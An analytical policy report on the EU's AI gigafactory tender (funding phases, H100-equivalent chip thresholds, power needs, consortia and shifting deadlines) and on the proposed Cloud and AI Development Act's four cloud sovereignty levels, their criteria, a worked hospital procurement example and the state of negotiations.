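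The most powerful EuroHPC supercomputer is JUPITER, in Germany. It ranks fifth in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), but the ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because most companies do not enter their AI clusters. JUPITER has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of top speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months, but only if it ran nothing else. A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

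The totals for sites and spending do not show how many companies use the AI factories or how busy the machines are. This is a serious gap, because the case for gigafactories depends on many European customers wanting more computing power than they can get now.

### Buying computing time before anyone builds

A gigafactory consortium pays for the building, the chips and the electricity. EuroHPC and the participating states sign a contract in advance to buy part of the computing time. They start paying once the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and continue for five years. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the tender, also included an option for bidders to receive public money up front, but EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide only for the purchase of computing time.

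This leaves the construction risk with the consortium, which gets no public money if it never finishes building. In return, it can show its bank a contract with a reliable customer.

Portugal's plans show how much private money an AI gigafactory requires. In July its government authorised spending up to €200 million between 2027 and 2033 on computing time at a site in the country, and it expects EuroHPC to match that in the first phase. ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026) puts total investment in the Portuguese part of the project at about €4 billion. The first public purchases would therefore equal about a tenth of the cost, and investors would have to recover the rest from private customers or later public contracts.

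In a medium-sized project, half of the public buyers' first purchase is for managed platforms on which researchers can train and adapt models, and half is for ready-made AI services, which suit public offices and small companies. In a large project, the split is 60 to 40.

### How much of the €30 billion is certain?

The tender has two lots, one for medium-sized and one for large gigafactories, and each project has two phases. The chip numbers below are minimums, in H100-equivalents.

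| | Medium (each) | Large (each) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase (maximum) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Chips, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Power for computing, full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

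EU funding is capped at €500 million each for four projects and €1 billion each for three, or €5 billion in total. Participating states must at least match it, which gives the €10 billion of public funding the Commission announced. The Commission expects at least another €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times.

Only the first phase has firm public funding. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which is still under negotiation. The firm public money, including the states' share, comes to €2 billion, about 7 per cent of the €30 billion total.

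The EU's purchases from a project also may not exceed 17 per cent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. To get the full €1 billion, a large project would have to spend this much on equipment alone:

€1 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

The tender documents give an estimated cost of at least €4 to 5 billion for a whole gigafactory. A large project that cost €5 billion could get no more than €850 million from the EU, even if none of that cost went on the building. The EU will not spend its full €5 billion unless the large sites cost much more than that.

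With the states' matching share, public buyers can contribute up to 34 per cent of the equipment cost. The definition of equipment includes AI chips, storage, networking, racks, cooling and software, but not the building, staff or electricity, so the public share of the full cost will be well below 34 per cent. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays an investigation by the news site Reporter, reaches the same conclusion about the full cost but wrongly says the contribution covers only the AI chips.

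### How many chips is 100,000 chips?

EuroHPC based the minimum sizes on JUPITER. A gigafactory must have three to four times as many advanced processors as the strongest AI factory, which Agence Europe rounds to 25,000:

3 × 25,000 = 75,000

4 × 25,000 = 100,000

Press reports often describe these as 100,000 of the latest chips. They are H100-equivalents, and the H100 dates from 2022, so a consortium can meet the minimum with far fewer new ones. The tender includes a formula for converting them. For each number format, from 32 bits down to 4, a chip gets a score P:

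P = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/C)

C is the chip's arithmetic speed and M is the speed at which its memory could keep it supplied, so a weakness in either lowers the score. A weighted average over all the formats gives the H100 a total of about 501. Nvidia's B200, at its advertised speeds, gets about 1,640:

1,640 ÷ 501 ≈ 3.3

A large gigafactory would therefore need about 30,000 B200s, and a medium one about 23,000. By TPP, a B200 equals only 2.3 H100s. The two ratios differ because the B200 can do 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 cannot.

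A large site must provide 150 megawatts of power, but about 30,000 B200s need only roughly 60, including cooling. The requirement is closer to what 100,000 H100s would use. Bidders may argue for less power. A consortium that used all 150 megawatts for B200s could run about 75,000 of them, equivalent to nearly 250,000 H100s. Bidders get no extra money for exceeding the minimum, although larger projects score better in the evaluation.

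Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A large gigafactory at its minimum final size would have a twelfth of that, and all seven together would have less than a fifth in their first phase. The €30 billion package is about a twentieth of what big American technology companies plan to spend on data centres this year, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*.

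The programme's seven sites would still more than double the EU's AI computing power, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

### Who wants to build one?

No consortium had submitted a bid by 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for projects this large have little reason to submit early. Anyone who had done so would have had to start again, because EuroHPC discarded all draft and submitted bids on 5 November for technical reasons. Several groups have made their plans public:

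- Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain.
- AIGF Northern brings together Telia, Nokia, the British cloud company Nscale and two smaller firms. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* says it plans sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.
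- The French telecoms companies Orange and Iliad belong to a consortium called AION.
- TIM would lead an Italian bid with the post office, Poste Italiane. The energy company Eni and the defence company Leonardo are also involved, according to Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato*.
- České Radiokomunikace (CRA), a Czech company, wants to expand a data centre that it is already building near Prague.

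The tender allows a project to cover several countries, as AIGF Northern's would, but at least one site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents. A project spread evenly over four countries would therefore have to be very large to qualify. If only one site reaches the threshold, the EU divides its purchases among all the project's sites in proportion to their chips.

Germany's position is less clear. Deutsche Telekom is considering a joint bid but has doubts about the economics, and TelecomTV also mentions a possible bid by Vodafone and the German construction company Hochtief. Eighteen member states, including Germany, have signed the joint purchasing agreement, while the nine that have not include the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria.

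### A deadline that keeps moving

| Date | Timetable |
|---|---|
| Early plans | Tender expected at the end of 2025, then in February 2026 |
| 30 July 2026 | Tender opens, with bids due by 12 November |
| October 2026 | Deadline moves to 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | Deadline for medium projects moves to 4 February 2027 |
| 25 November 2026 | Deadline for large projects moves to 30 December |

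EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the February date to member states needing time to complete their budgets and commit the money. Virkkunen gave the same explanation in Lisbon on 9 November. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that she called the delay "very regrettable" but said projects worth billions require several countries and companies to work together. She also said the larger projects were still on course for 3 December. On 25 November, EuroHPC extended that deadline too, to give bidders more time to prepare.

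Some of the companies are losing patience. Jan Kavalírek, who works on CRA's project, said that another unexpected delay did not look very professional and that bidders need predictable rules. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion, twice the present sum.

When the tender opened, the Commission expected gigafactories to be operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). That now looks optimistic. Virkkunen hopes projects can start within a year. If a consortium signed its contract in November 2027 and used the full 18 months allowed for setting up, it would open in May 2029. The second phase could take up to 12 more months once the money is available. By then, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents will probably be modest. A fixed minimum in H100s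 becomes outdated as chips improve, as does a fixed threshold for training compute, although the tender favours bids with the latest chips.

### American chips in a sovereign data centre

The Commission wants the gigafactories to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, but nearly all their AI chips will be American designs. Following the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware. The letters may reduce the risk of a shortage, but they do not reduce Europe's dependence on American chip designs.

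The Commission responds in part that Europe can control a site without making its chips. Each project needs a coordinator under EU control, and qualified staff in the EU must run the essential systems. Operating data must stay in the EU and under EU jurisdiction, and bidders should plan to have European-controlled software running within four years of the site's opening. These rules would help protect data from foreign court demands but would not secure the supply of new chips if Washington restricted it.

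The data rule also covers telemetry, so it may conflict with the tracking software that Nvidia will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install. A consortium that has to install the software would need to show that it can comply with both the rule and Nvidia's requirement.

The Commission also argues that large, predictable purchases will encourage European companies to design AI processors and eventually make them in the EU, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The tender encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase but does not require it. Europe's planned leading-edge factory will not be ready before 2030, so the gigafactories will probably use American chips for most of their first contracts.

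### Who will rent the rest?

Demand is the more immediate problem, because public buyers will take only a minority of the computing time a consortium has to sell. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes these public purchases as guaranteed demand. Industry experts told Reporter that very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. They estimated that 30 per cent of current demand is for training and 70 per cent for using finished models.

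The experts also complained that the tender requires an equal split between training and use, but they seem to have misunderstood the 50–50 split in medium projects. That split is between managed platforms and ready-made services. It applies only to the time that public bodies buy, and they can change it in later contracts. A consortium can sell the rest of its capacity for whatever its customers want, and the same chips can usually handle both training and use. Selling access to finished models, however, would put the consortium in direct competition with the American hyperscalers, which have far more capacity and existing customers.

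Virkkunen responds to doubts about the programme by saying that the Commission expected four or five interested groups in 2025 and received 77 proposals for 60 locations. This is good evidence that companies would like to build gigafactories with public support, but much weaker evidence that anyone will rent them, since the proposals came from would-be sellers. Signed customers would be better evidence of demand. CRA has agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want to use tens of megawatts.

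Another solution in the tender is to let hyperscalers rent part of a gigafactory. They could run their own services there without meeting all the site's rules on sovereignty and data, although the screening of users would still apply. This could make a project much easier to finance. But a European programme would then be providing capacity for the companies Europe wants to depend on less, so the public governance body that oversees each site should watch how much they rent.

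### Power for the gigafactories

A gigafactory needs much less electricity than the biggest American projects. All seven together must provide at least 930 megawatts for computing, about half of what the Paducah campus will be able to draw. But even one site can strain a local grid. Key4biz names grid capacity as one of the main challenges for Italy's bid, along with the 18-month deadline for getting a site running.

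Bidders must show that they will have enough power. On 26 November Portugal's government declared its bid a matter of national strategic interest, which secures a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes (roughly 260 megawatts) if the bid wins, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). That should be enough for a large gigafactory and its cooling. A government can therefore solve much of the power problem for one favoured project, but doing so for a whole industry is harder.

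### CADA and the 15 per cent goal

CADA covers data centres more generally. To triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years, it would create acceleration zones, where companies should be able to build data centres faster, and a special status for strategic projects.

Faster approval could help companies that already have money, chips and customers. CADA would provide little new money for companies that lack these, and faster permits would not add electricity supply or demand for computing time. American cloud companies are well placed to use the new zones because they already dominate the European cloud market, so Europe could triple its computing capacity without European companies owning much more than they do now.

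Tripling is also less ambitious than it sounds. It requires growth of about 25 per cent a year over five years, or 17 per cent over seven. AI chips get about 40 per cent more efficient each year, so the computing power that European data centres could hold would grow by roughly 64 to 74 per cent a year. The world's AI computing power recently grew by 160 per cent in one year. At that pace, Europe's share would fall even if CADA met its goal, unless AI used a much larger part of European data centre capacity.

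This makes another recent proposal look very optimistic. In late November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI published a blueprint that would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, EUbusiness reports. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026. Fifteen per cent of the resulting 45 million is almost 7 million, more than eleven times the combined minimum size of all seven gigafactories, and the total will keep growing until 2030. Europe could reach that share only with private investment on a scale it has not yet seen, and neither the tender nor CADA gives much reason to expect that.

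### The British programmes

The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has its own version of both approaches. Its AI Research Resource gives researchers and small companies time on public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100 and less than a quarter of JUPITER's capacity. The government wants to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030, and in January 2026 it announced £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times as powerful.

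AI Growth Zones resemble CADA's acceleration zones. The UK government helps data-centre developers in these zones with planning permission and grid connections, and private companies pay for most of the construction. By the end of January 2026, it had named five zones, in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

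## Which cloud services would count as sovereign in the European Union?

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would sort cloud services for public bodies into four grades, called Union assurance levels. An American company's European subsidiary could reach level 1 fairly easily and might reach level 2. It could not reach level 4, and it could reach level 3 only if the Commission formally recognised the United States, which would be very hard to justify under current American law.

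### What Europe is worried about

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the European cloud market, and European providers' share roughly halved between 2017 and 2022, to 15 per cent, according to the Commission's proposal. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports a steeper fall, from 26 to 10 per cent between 2017 and 2020, probably because it counts different services. cep's *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, a think-tank paper, puts the market at about €87 billion in 2022, so 15 per cent of it would have been worth about €13 billion.

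The Commission is concerned that another government could use its power over foreign cloud companies to get European data or stop a service; the companies' large market share is not dangerous in itself.

The fear about data comes mostly from the US CLOUD Act of 2018. In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin, and Microsoft fought it in court for years. Congress settled the question with the Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever the servers are. Investigators still need a warrant to read the content of messages. In June 2025, the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

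Customers can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the keys themselves. This is harder with AI, because a chip usually has to decrypt the data before it can work on it.

The best-known case of a lost service is that of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025, and American companies generally may not provide services to people under sanctions. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court itself. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection", which leaves it unclear who decided to disconnect him. In October 2025 the court decided to replace its Microsoft office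 software with a German open-source package.

The known facts concern one person's account, though people often describe the case as Washington switching off a court. The case is still a good reason to worry, because the sanctions needed no new law and no order aimed at Microsoft. If Washington had sanctioned the whole court, Microsoft would have had little legal room to keep serving it. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* gives the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models as another example.

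### What each level requires

The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). A service must meet every criterion for its level and all lower levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | By the provider | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |
| Servers | In the EU, unless the customer asks otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
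| Staff | Support staff may be elsewhere | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Foreign control of the provider | Possible | Possible, with safeguards | Only from a recognised country | Ruled out |
| Foreign software | Possible | Possible, with code audits and a plan to replace it | As level 2 | Only if no foreign party controls its development |
| Security certificate | None specified | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |

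Customer data must normally stay in the EU at every level. Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so Chinese-owned providers would probably fail level 1.

At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider has to show that its owner and its owner's government cannot access customer data, interrupt the service or make the provider apply foreign sanctions. The evidence auditors should ask for includes proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for data. A strict reading could exclude an American subsidiary whose parent is subject to the CLOUD Act, but a more lenient auditor might accept encryption and a separate management structure.

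From level 2 upwards, even a European provider with a subsidiary in another country must keep that subsidiary away from its European systems, because a foreign court could otherwise use the subsidiary to reach the data.

The criteria do not cover hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips, even though the United States can restrict the supply of new ones. Software may be the harder problem for European providers at that level, since American companies and foundations maintain a lot of the open-source software that clouds run on.

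### Can an American subsidiary reach level 3?

Summaries of the proposal disagree. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* says American companies with separate European structures might reach level 2 "or potentially level 3, depending on implementation".

The text gives a clearer answer. At level 3 neither the provider nor the subcontractors involved may be under the control of a foreign country or a company established in one. A German company that Amazon owns is under Amazon's control, wherever its servers and staff are, so it fails. The only exception is for providers from countries that the Commission has recognised under Article 18. (The annex refers to Article 19, which is about self-assessment and is evidently a mistake.)

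Article 18 sets six conditions, and a country must meet all of them. There can be no official decision on the United States before CADA is law, but its chances look poor:

| Condition for the country | Does the United States meet it? |
|---|---|
| A relevant EU decision that it protects personal data adequately | Partly, since the decision covers only companies that join a certification scheme |
| No control over providers that conflicts with EU limits on access to non-personal data | Doubtful, because of the CLOUD Act |
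| No power to make providers cut a service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept | No |
| No measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology | Probably not, because of export controls |
| A market open to EU cloud services | Probably |
| Equivalent access to public contracts | Arguable |

Even after recognition, each provider would need an audit and the same safeguards as at level 2. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen therefore understated the obstacles when she said the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach".

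The sanctions condition may be too strict for the Commission's purposes. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which are natural candidates for recognition, but all three can impose their own sanctions. It might have to interpret the condition loosely to recognise any country, and American companies would then ask for the same treatment.

### Where the American "sovereign clouds" would fit

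American companies have responded to European worries with special versions of their services. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026, with separate infrastructure and staff in the EU. Microsoft has promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European services, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland. Google has licensed its software to S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales.

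The Commission says in its proposal that such tailored offers do not address the core problem, because foreign laws still reach the provider. That fits Amazon's and Microsoft's offers better than S3NS, where the operator is European. The likely results under CADA are:

| Provider | Highest likely level | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned company in Germany | 2 | American ownership |
| European-controlled company running licensed American software | 3 | The American company controls the software's development |
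| European company that controls its own software | 4 | |

The annexes explicitly allow joint ventures between European and foreign companies, but auditors have to look beyond who owns the shares. They should examine veto rights, large loans and very long supply contracts, as well as every owner with a stake of 5 per cent or more. A joint venture that could not survive without its American supplier might therefore count as American-controlled. How auditors treat these contracts will matter a great deal, because European companies using American software may be the main source of level 3 services in the first few years.

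### A hospital buys cloud services

Suppose a public hospital authority needs cloud services for patient records, appointments and its public website.

The government, not the hospital, first decides how much protection these uses need. Each member state has a year from CADA's entry into force to identify public activities that help preserve "public order" in areas including health, energy, transport, defence and policing. It then assigns each activity level 2, 3 or 4, considering how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption would do. The Commission supplies the method and can overrule a level it considers inappropriate. In this example, the government chooses level 3 for patient records and level 2 for appointments. The website is not among the activities it identified, so level 1 is enough.

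A buyer such as a hospital checks a public register of recognised services. To be listed at level 2 or above, a provider chooses and pays an independent auditor, then applies to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. That authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states then have 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides. At level 1, the provider assesses itself and the authority checks the paperwork, but small and medium-sized companies are exempt from that check.

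An American subsidiary with level 2 could now bid for the appointments system but not for the patient records. The draft is not this clear, however. Governments assess individual activities, but Article 30 applies to any authority "whose activities have been identified", so the hospital might also need level 2 for its website. The article also requires a service at "level 2, 3 or 4" without saying that it must be the level the government chose. An introductory passage says the level should be the appropriate one, but the law would be clearer if Parliament and the Council put that in the article.

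For "innovative" cloud services and AI systems, the hospital must also give points for what a bidder contributes to the European cloud and AI industry, such as using European software or chips. The proposal suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. If the appointments system includes a new AI assistant, the scores might look like this:

| Bidder | Price and quality (out of 105) | European added value (out of 15) | Total |
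|---|---|---|---|
| American subsidiary | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| European company | 82 | 13 | 95 |

The European company wins this tender, but it would have lost if it had scored 79 on price and quality. Article 32 also says that European added value must not be "decisive" in awarding the contract. It is plainly decisive in this tender, so the losing bidder would have a good argument in court.

The hospital can ignore the levels in exceptional cases, namely if no recognised service can do the job, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bid, or if compliance would cost a disproportionate amount. Otherwise, if its present records system falls short of level 3, it has to move within a reasonable period of at most 12 months, which is a short time for moving a hospital's records. A small hospital could get help by buying through a contract that the Commission negotiates for many public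 bodies.

A private hospital would not have to do any of this at first, though it could assess its own risks voluntarily. The Commission could later make assessments and protective measures compulsory for private companies in critical sectors.

### What Gaia-X and the stalled certificate taught

Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2019 and 2020 to connect European cloud providers through common standards. The project admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members, and the French provider Scaleway left in 2021 in protest at the large foreign companies' influence. Gaia-X produced specifications and labels but no serious competitor to the largest cloud providers. The project's chief executive, quoted in Raconteur, later admitted that there was "never a common definition of what digital sovereignty means".

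The European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), a planned EU security certificate, ran into the same disagreement. The EU's cybersecurity agency published a first draft in 2020. Later drafts reserved the highest grade for providers protected from foreign law. France wanted this protection, which its national certificate, SecNumCloud, already required. The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the countries that objected, partly because they feared losing access to good American services. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership rules, which disappointed their supporters, and the EU has still not adopted the scheme.

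The Commission concluded that it should separate security from sovereignty. CADA deals with ownership and foreign laws, while the EUCS would cover technical security. This is sensible, because a service can be very secure against hackers while its provider still has to obey a foreign court. But CADA's level 2 and above rely on an EUCS certificate that does not yet exist. Until it does, providers would use national certificates or, where there are none, show that they meet the highest applicable standards. The same service could therefore face different security tests in different countries.

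The Commission has also tried a more flexible approach in its own purchasing. Its tender guidance gives bidders a sovereignty score across eight objectives, so a strong result on one can make up for a weaker result on another, which CADA's levels do not allow.

### Too weak or too strict?

CADA has critics on both sides. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future and Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that it would probably preserve the status quo. About 70 per cent of public-sector activities would need only level 1, which American companies can meet while still subject to the CLOUD Act. The Commission expects only 1 per cent of public services to need level 4. If the two estimates count the same things, levels 2 and 3 would cover the remaining 29 per cent, and American companies could still compete for the level 2 share.

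Warso and Irion also warn that the levels could limit what public bodies can demand. A town that wants level 3 for its school records may not be able to require it if the government has not linked those records to public order. The Commission's memorandum describes level 1 as a minimum, which suggests that the town could ask for more, but the legal article itself has no such provision. Warso and Irion also identify a gap in the rules on AI training. From level 2 upwards, foreign companies may not train AI on data generated by the use of a service, but the ban does not clearly cover files that customers upload.

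The Commission responds that requirements should be proportionate, since most public services do not handle data that would justify the cost of the highest sovereignty levels. This is reasonable for a museum's website, but less convincing for the many services that hold moderately sensitive data, because their combined records could reveal a great deal about a country's citizens.

The trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the levels discriminatory. In one sense they are, because two identical services can get different grades solely because of who controls the provider. The legal question is whether the EU may do this. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement normally gives American companies access to European public contracts but allows exceptions necessary to protect public order. The Commission relies on that exception and adds that foreign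 companies can still sell at the lower levels.

Warso and Irion want to drop the public-order test, or at least define it broadly, so that more services could require a high level. But the test is the EU's main legal defence, and excluding an American company from a library catalogue would be harder to justify as protecting public order. A broader definition that still covers health, tax and social security records would be easier to defend than no test at all.

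European industry groups have also asked for changes. Eurosmart (2026), a digital security group, wants regular reviews of the criteria and more reporting on how public bodies use the levels. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, supports the proposal, though it asks for "ambitious but proportionate" requirements and less overlap with other EU laws. Several of its members sell services built on American software, so they would benefit if joint ventures could reach level 3.

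The US government opposed this kind of rule before CADA existed. Its trade office listed the ownership requirements in the draft EUCS as a trade barrier, and in February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The US is therefore likely to press for recognition under Article 18. Warso and Irion want the Commission to hold a public consultation before any such decision and to publish its reasons. These steps would make it harder to exchange recognition for lower tariffs.

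### Where the negotiations stand

Parliament's two lead negotiators on the proposal, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on 11 November 2026. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) says they accept the four levels but fear "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". Providers would apply in the country of their main establishment, which a large company has some freedom to choose. The negotiators want common standards and accredited auditors so that each level means the same thing across the EU. That would help, though providers might still choose and pay their own auditors.

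Parliament has not yet adopted the draft as its position. Parliament and the Council have equal say over the law, and the countries that disagreed over the EUCS may well disagree again over foreign ownership at level 3. The Commission aims for adoption in the last quarter of 2027. The law would apply a year after it enters into force, so public bodies would have to follow the levels from about the end of 2028. Some could still be moving their data a year later.

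The timetable could leave the register of recognised cloud services almost empty when public bodies first have to use it. Member states would have until the day the rules start to apply to name the authorities that recognise services, and recognition can then take four months. Unless governments act early, many public bodies would have to rely on the exceptions.
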